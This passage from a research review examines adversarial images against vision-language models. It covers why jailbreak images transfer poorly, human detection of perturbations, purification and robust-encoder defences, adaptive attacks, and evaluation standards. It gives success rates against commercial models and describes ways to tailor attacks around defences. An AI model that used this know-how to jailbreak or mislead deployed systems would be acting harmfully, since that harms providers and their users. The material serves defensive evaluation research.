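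In the first-order account, a weakly aligned perturbation eventually succeeds if the budget is large enough. An attack without a budget can make a large change, but it may stop much earlier because the loss is already low once the surrogate complies. The failures are therefore consistent with weak but nonzero alignment. They show that removing the budget is not enough by itself to make a jailbreak image transfer.

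### Too much freedom?

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that jailbreak images may transfer poorly because the optimiser has too many possible images to choose from. They compare image attacks with GCG, which searches for a short string of text to add to a request. GCG strings found on open language models have jailbroken commercial ones. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of up to 160,000, there are at most 160,000²⁰ strings, or about 10¹⁰⁴. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values with 256 possible levels each, so there are about 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible images.

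This would explain why eight models were as easy to jailbreak together as one. With so many values to adjust, the optimiser can fit a separate solution for each model into the same image without having to find one that they share. There would then be no reason to expect the image to jailbreak a ninth model.

Freedom to change pixels can't be the whole explanation, because attacks that produce false descriptions also have plenty of it. At ε = 16, a pixel value can take up to 33 levels, so a 224 by 224 pixel image has up to about 10 to the power of 229,000 versions, and perturbations chosen from that range do transfer. The number of adjustable values also stayed the same in the experiments on near-identical models, yet transfer improved greatly once the attacked models resembled the victim.

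More freedom may even increase the number of shared solutions. Tramèr and colleagues found that, among the digit classifiers they studied, sets of adversarial directions with more dimensions were more likely to intersect. But the optimiser can still miss the shared solutions, particularly if solutions that work only on the surrogates are far more common. More freedom probably makes it easier to overfit jailbreak images to the surrogates, and whether an overfitted image still works on the target depends on how similar the models are.

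### Differences in the connector

The VLM that resisted jailbreak images from eight of its relatives may have done so because of how its connector was trained. Like many VLMs, it was trained in two stages, first the connector alone and then the connector and language model together, whereas its relatives skipped the first stage. All of them started from the same weights, but the first stage changed this VLM's connector before the second began. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way image vectors enter the language model plays a critical role in transfer.

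An invented example with vectors of two numbers shows how this could happen. Two VLMs have the same encoder and start from the same language model. Connector A passes the encoder's two numbers on unchanged, and connector B swaps them. A car produces the encoder vector (0.6, 0.8), which reaches one language model as (0.6, 0.8) and the other as (0.8, 0.6). Both models output "car", because each learned in training to recognize cars from its own connector's output. A false description therefore transfers if an image of something else is altered to produce the car's encoder vector. Both language models also inherited a weakness at (−3, 5), far from the vector of any photograph. A jailbreak image that produces this vector through connector A produces (5, −3) through connector B, where there is no weakness, so the jailbreak doesn't transfer.

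Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, looked for such differences in real VLMs. They ran 100 small photographs through pairs of models and compared the vectors representing each photograph at several points. Just after the connector, no pair had similar vectors, but in the last layer of the language model, VLMs built on the same language model had highly similar ones.

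They then bypassed the encoder and connector by directly optimising the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks transferred, which is strong evidence that the connector was the obstacle. The result may depend on the VLMs having related language models, because similar attacks failed to transfer between independently developed ones in another part of the study. Outsiders also can't use this method on a closed model, because they can upload images but can't insert vectors behind the connector.

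This explanation has trouble accounting for Chameleon, which has no connector of this kind, yet jailbreak images still failed to transfer from it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two Chameleon models also represent images too differently from each other, but they did not test models with Chameleon's design.

### Input space and representation space

Gupta and colleagues have a more general explanation. They argue that attacks on the input can transfer because all models receive it in the same form. Each model forms its own internal representation of that input, so they argue that attacks on the representation don't transfer unless the models' representations happen to align.

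The proof uses two networks. The first computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is a list of weights. The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and an attack that changes the input transfers perfectly.

If the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). For example, let w = (1, 0) and δ = (1, 0), and let Q rotate vectors by 90 degrees. The first output rises by 1, but the second doesn't change because Qδ = (0, 1).

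If Q is a random rotation (possibly with a reflection) and δ is the most damaging vector of a given length for the first network, the share of its effect that carries over is

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖₂²

This is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Its average is 0 and its typical size is 1/√H, where H is the number of entries in the representation. For H = 4,096, a common size in language models, typically about 1.6% of the effect carries over to the second network, and half the time it is in the wrong direction. Under the paper's bound, the probability of even a 10% effect, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

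Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also tested the idea experimentally. They trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations of the input worked about as well, or slightly less well, on copies that weren't used to compute them. Perturbations added to an inner layer were as effective as input perturbations on the attacked copies but hardly transferred to the others, apart from some success at the first layer.

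In language models, researchers optimised 80 vectors and placed them before the request, in the form the model normally receives words. These vectors jailbroke the attacked model in many runs but almost always failed on independently developed models. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed in the amount and kind of additional training. The average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9 for pairs of these versions and below 0.05 for independent models. Attack strength varied considerably between runs, which weakens the evidence from the failed transfers. The related versions also share nearly everything else, so their successful transfer can't be attributed to aligned representations alone.

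Unlike the images, text attacks did transfer between VLMs. The researchers optimised strings on two Prismatic VLMs at a time and tested them on 14 others, with no image attached. Some strings worked on up to 100% of requests on a new model, although a single string's success rate could range from 0 to 100% across models. Strings seemed to transfer better between VLMs with the same language model, while the image encoder made little difference. Rando and colleagues also found that text transferred better than images to LLaVA-1.6. Their best GCG string raised the share of harmful answers from 8.8% to 41.3% on that model, but the strings reached at most 6.3% on Chameleon-30B.

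### Why an image would count as an internal attack

The distinction between attacking a model's input and attacking its internal activity doesn't obviously explain why jailbreak images fail to transfer, because pixels are an input too. Gupta and colleagues answer that text is the native input of the language model in a VLM, and that an image acts more like a disturbance of its internal activity. This is an analogy, and taken literally it would wrongly imply that false descriptions don't transfer either, since they also reach the language model through an image.

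The proof suggests a way to reconcile the two. An input-space attack transfers perfectly between models that compute the same function. Different VLMs compute nearly the same function when they describe a picture, because their developers train them all to describe pictures correctly. That training doesn't make the same strange images weaken refusals in every model. On this reading, transfer depends on whether the models have learned the same response to what the attacker puts in the image, and the connector is one place where their responses diverge. This explanation fits the results for both goals, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

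### How fair is the comparison?

Jailbreak and description studies can differ in how specific each perturbation is, as well as in their goals. M-Attack computes a new perturbation for each image and target, while Schaeffer and colleagues required one image to work for all requests. Gupta and colleagues list this among several differences that might explain why some other image attacks on VLMs have transferred, but say it is unclear which matters most. Rando and colleagues provide some evidence, because they also made a separate image for each request. Those images transferred no better, so the obstacle in that case was not the need for one image to work for all requests.

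The quality of the attack also matters. Simple gradient attacks rarely produce false descriptions on commercial models either, and success rates rose only when researchers added random crops and well-chosen surrogates. Schaeffer and colleagues used an ensemble but otherwise plain optimisation, because they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. They acknowledge that such attacks might have given significantly different results, and they don't claim that transferable jailbreak images cannot exist. Jailbreak images may therefore transfer less partly because researchers have put less work into them.

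Measurement can also make jailbreak images seem to transfer better than they do. In an earlier study, Niu and others claimed that their jailbreak images transferred between open VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Niu and others counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense, and gave no rates for the models without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of the study's example requests to the same victim model without an image, it gave almost the same harmful answer. The success rate claimed for that model, about 25%, was also close to the rates Schaeffer and colleagues had measured on their own VLMs without any attack.

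Later evidence suggests that some transfer to commercial models is possible. *Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) reports average jailbreak rates of 17% to 35% on three older commercial models at ε = 32, though another passage gives higher averages, up to 55%. The paper gives no rates for those models without an attack. Even 55% is well below the 95% that M-Attack reached on GPT-4o for false descriptions with half the perturbation budget, although the two kinds of study judge success too differently for an exact comparison.

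## Does poor transfer at small budgets protect a closed system?

Most published attacks on commercial models fail at ε = 4, but that doesn't make the models safe. Researchers set a budget so that they can compare results, and an attacker can exceed it. Safety therefore depends partly on the drawbacks of a larger budget for the attacker, mainly that people are more likely to notice the change.

### What people notice

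Zhao and colleagues showed people 50 images in random order, 25 perturbed with M-Attack-V2 and 25 unaltered, and asked them to label each one as perturbed or clean.

| | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed images labelled "perturbed" | 27.4% | 42% |
| Clean images labelled "perturbed" | 6.9% | 2% |
| All images labelled correctly | 60% | 70% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last row. The participants were cautious about calling images perturbed. At ε = 16 they labelled only about 11 of the 50 images as perturbed, although 25 were. More suspicious viewers would probably have caught more of the perturbed images but also raised more false alarms.

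The percentages are averages over ten groups of users, but the paper doesn't report group size, viewing time or screen type. The participants knew to look for perturbations, so an unsuspecting viewer would probably notice fewer, though someone who could compare each image with the original would probably notice more. The study tested only these two budgets, not ε = 4 or ε = 32.

A second study shows that attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in visibility. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks at ε = 16. The researchers told them that exactly half the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed, though all 40 were. Participants picked 84% of AnyAttack's images, 54% of SSA-CWA's, 32% of M-Attack-V2's and 30% of M-Attack's. These rates have to average 50%, so they rank the attacks but don't show how often people would notice each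 one by itself.

The ranking evidently depends on the pattern of a perturbation as well as its size. SSA-CWA changes pixel values by about 15 levels on average and AnyAttack by about 14, yet participants picked AnyAttack's images far more often.

### What a larger budget gains the attacker

We can roughly estimate an attacker's chance of both fooling the model and getting past a person looking for perturbations by multiplying M-Attack-V2's success rate in the budget test by the share of its images that participants failed to flag. This assumes that success and visibility are unrelated, which nobody has checked.

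| Victim | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50% | 55% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71% | 58% |

Against Grok, the attacker would do better with the smaller budget, because M-Attack-V2 already succeeds on nearly every image at ε = 8. The differences for the other three models are small. A person checking the images therefore removes much of the advantage of a larger budget. If software passes uploaded images to the model without anyone looking at them, a more visible perturbation has no downside for the attacker.

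A low success rate is also less reassuring when the attacker can try again. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 13% of pairs with GPT-6 Astra at ε = 4. If five attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. Repeated attempts at a difficult target would succeed less often, but an attacker can often choose an easier image. They can also test each image on the public service first, although the provider can then see the failed attempts.

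### Cleaning the image first

A provider can try to remove perturbations before the image reaches the vision encoder. Zhao and colleagues tested JPEG compression and diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then reconstructs it. These are M-Attack-V2's success rates:

| Cleaning | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
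| Mild purification (25 steps) | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Strong purification (75 steps) | 7% | 6% | 8% |

JPEG compression made a clear difference only on Gemini. Strong purification stopped nearly every attack, leaving success rates of 6% to 8%. The weaker attacks in the same test had similar rates, from 0% to 7%.

The purification method, DiffPure, comes from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. DiffPure first mixes the perturbed image x′ with noise w:

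xₜ = √c · x′ + √(1 − c) · w

The number c starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the number of noise steps t increases. The network then removes the noise step by step. It has learned what ordinary photographs look like, so it tends to restore the armchair without the perturbation.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and perturbed images steadily more alike. But noise also hides the differences between one photograph and another, so too much of it would erase the armchair too. They also bound the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original x. With high probability,

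‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

where γ is zero without noise and grows as noise is added, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The last two terms limit the damage that purification can do, and this limit becomes looser as the noise increases. The bound doesn't prove that purification removes the perturbation, because the full size of δ remains in the first term. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

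If the test used the most common settings, 1,000 steps in total with noise increasing linearly, the typical noise on a pixel value would be about 12 levels after 25 steps and 31 after 75. M-Attack-V2 changes a pixel value by about 10 levels on average, so the noise after 25 steps would be about as large as the perturbation. But random noise affects a model much less than an adversarial perturbation of the same size, which may be why so much of the attack survives mild purification.

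"Strong" is also relative. According to *LightPure* (2024), DiffPure usually needs 7.5% to 15% of the full number of noise steps, depending on the dataset. If there are 1,000 steps in full, 75 is the bottom of that range. Nie and colleagues used 30% in their examples of faces perturbed at ε = 16.

### What purification costs

Zhao and colleagues note that purification at 75 steps comes close to regenerating the image. They report how well purification stops attacks but not how well the three models describe clean images afterward. If purification blurred the small print on a receipt until the model couldn't read it, the test would still count the attack as failed.

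Other researchers describe this drawback but do not establish how large it is. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) warns that too much noise can remove the meaning of an image, while too little leaves the perturbation in place. *CoDefend* (2025) criticises the quality of the images DiffPure produces when used in a defence for VLMs, and instead trains an image generator on pairs of perturbed and clean images to restore the original more faithfully. Purification also takes time in proportion to the number of denoising steps, which *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) calls a critical bottleneck for practical use.

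Cleaning methods that need less compute are less effective. Jia and colleagues tested six of them at ε = 16 and averaged the success rates over six commercial models, using 100 pairs per model and the stricter similarity threshold of 0.5.

| Cleaning | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 86% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 56% | 80% |
| Fewer colour levels (16 per channel) | 51% | 78% |
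| Total-variation smoothing | 50% | 74% |
| ComDefend, a learned cleaner | 37% | 62% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 34% | 61% |
| DISCO, a learned cleaner | 30% | 59% |

The median filter, an old and simple method that replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, did about as well as the two learned cleaners. IAU-FOA still succeeded 59% of the time against the best of the six methods.

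Reducing an image to 16 colour levels makes the perturbation coarser but doesn't weaken it on average. The levels are about 17 apart and the perturbation never exceeds 16, but values near a rounding boundary can still cross it. A perturbation of 8 pushes about 8 in 17 values over a boundary, and each of those moves by 17, so the average change is still 8.

### Attacks adapted to the cleaning

Neither group reports adapting its attack to these defences. An attacker who expects purification could place an open diffusion model in front of the surrogates and compute gradients through both. The gradient has to pass through every denoising step, so a straightforward calculation needs more memory as the number of steps grows. Nie and colleagues kept memory use constant by calculating the gradient with a second equation. In their adaptive tests on ImageNet classifiers, DiffPure's accuracy was up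 to 7.68 percentage points higher than that of adversarially trained models.

Later work weakened that result. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an adaptive attack that beat earlier ones by a large margin. *ADBM* (2024) argued that earlier tests of DiffPure were insufficient and built a stronger one, which uses the full gradient and averages it over many random draws of the noise. These are white-box attacks, so they don't measure how often an adapted perturbation would transfer to GPT-4o, but they show that a defence can look much stronger before anyone designs an attack for it. The 7% success rate on GPT-4o therefore applies to an attacker who didn't expect purification.

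The same caution applies to *CoDefend*. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published adaptive attack that had broken the defence, but describes this as a gap in the research rather than proof that the defence can withstand one.

### Encoders trained to resist perturbations

A developer can train the vision encoder on perturbed images instead of cleaning them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, put several such encoders into LLaVA and attacked the whole model at ε = 8 with white-box access. They used 500 images from each of six datasets. Caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

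| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | Questions about text in images, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% | 42.9% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% | 31.0% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% | 22.6% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% | 39.0% |

FARE is a CLIP encoder retrained to resist perturbations while keeping its output close to the original encoder's. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on a very large scale with perturbed images and their captions. AdvXL-G was trained in a similar way, then adversarially trained on ImageNet labels.

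How much ordinary accuracy a robust model loses depends heavily on how it was trained. AdvXL-G answered about half as many questions about text in images as ordinary CLIP did, while AdvXLCLIP-L lost only 4 points. Even AdvXLCLIP-L lost more than half of its caption score under attack.

Adversarial training of the full VLM helped only when the encoder was already robust. With the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised the score on attacked questions from 25.9% to 30.2% and lowered the clean score from 51.9% to 49.4%. With ordinary CLIP, it cut the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the scores under attack at zero.

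These white-box results are also relevant to transfer, because a white-box attacker could use any perturbation that a transfer attacker might find. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a budget therefore also withstands every transfer attack within it. But researchers can test only the white-box attacks they have, and a transferred perturbation sometimes succeeds where those fail. The tests above also stop at ε = 8, while most transfer attacks on commercial models use ε = 16.

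Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to the image before the model sees it can protect ordinary encoders, and this takes much less compute than using robust ones. The noise raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged gradients over noisy copies. It didn't protect against fully adaptive white-box attackers. It may also be weaker against transfer attacks like M-Attack-V2, whose perturbations have to work across many crops and several encoders. Mild purification also adds noise, and M-Attack-V2 still succeeded against it on 72% of images with GPT-4o.

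### A fair standard, a poor forecast

Tests need some limit on the perturbation, because a test without one would reveal nothing about the model. A small budget can also separate models that look equally vulnerable at ε = 16, as it does with Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. An attack that succeeds at ε = 4 is serious because it needs only a very faint change to the image.

Failure at ε = 4 is much weaker evidence of safety. It shows that particular perturbations, made on particular surrogates, didn't work within a limit that attackers don't have to follow. In the earlier invented example, an alignment of 0.05 meant a transfer budget of 10. If someone releases an open model more like the victim and the alignment rises to 0.15, the required budget falls to about 3.3. An attack at ε = 4 then succeeds where it used to fail, even though the victim hasn't changed. The provider can't control which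 open models other people release.

Poor transfer at small budgets protects a closed system only where something outside the model limits the attacker to small perturbations, such as staff who compare each image with a trusted original. Even then, it protects only against existing attacks.

### What a sound evaluation would report

A sound evaluation of a closed system would estimate the smallest budget that works for each image, raising the budget until the attack succeeds or viewers notice nearly every perturbation. It would show the same images to human viewers, some of whom haven't been told that the images may be perturbed. Readers could then see how much more often the attack succeeds as the perturbations become more visible. The evaluation would also need a clean-image baseline and repeated runs because of the scoring problems described earlier.

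Evaluators should run several strong attacks with different surrogates and adapt the attacks to the system's image processing. For every defence, they should report accuracy on clean images, including images of text, next to the attack success rate. They should also state the model version and the date, and repeat the tests when a better attack appears.

The most informative test is a white-box attack on the deployed system, which only the provider or an auditor with access to the weights can run. The provider could publish the result in the model's system card, where a company describes its safety tests. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues compare their success rates with figures from a system card, so their papers don't show whether the providers' own tests gave similar results.
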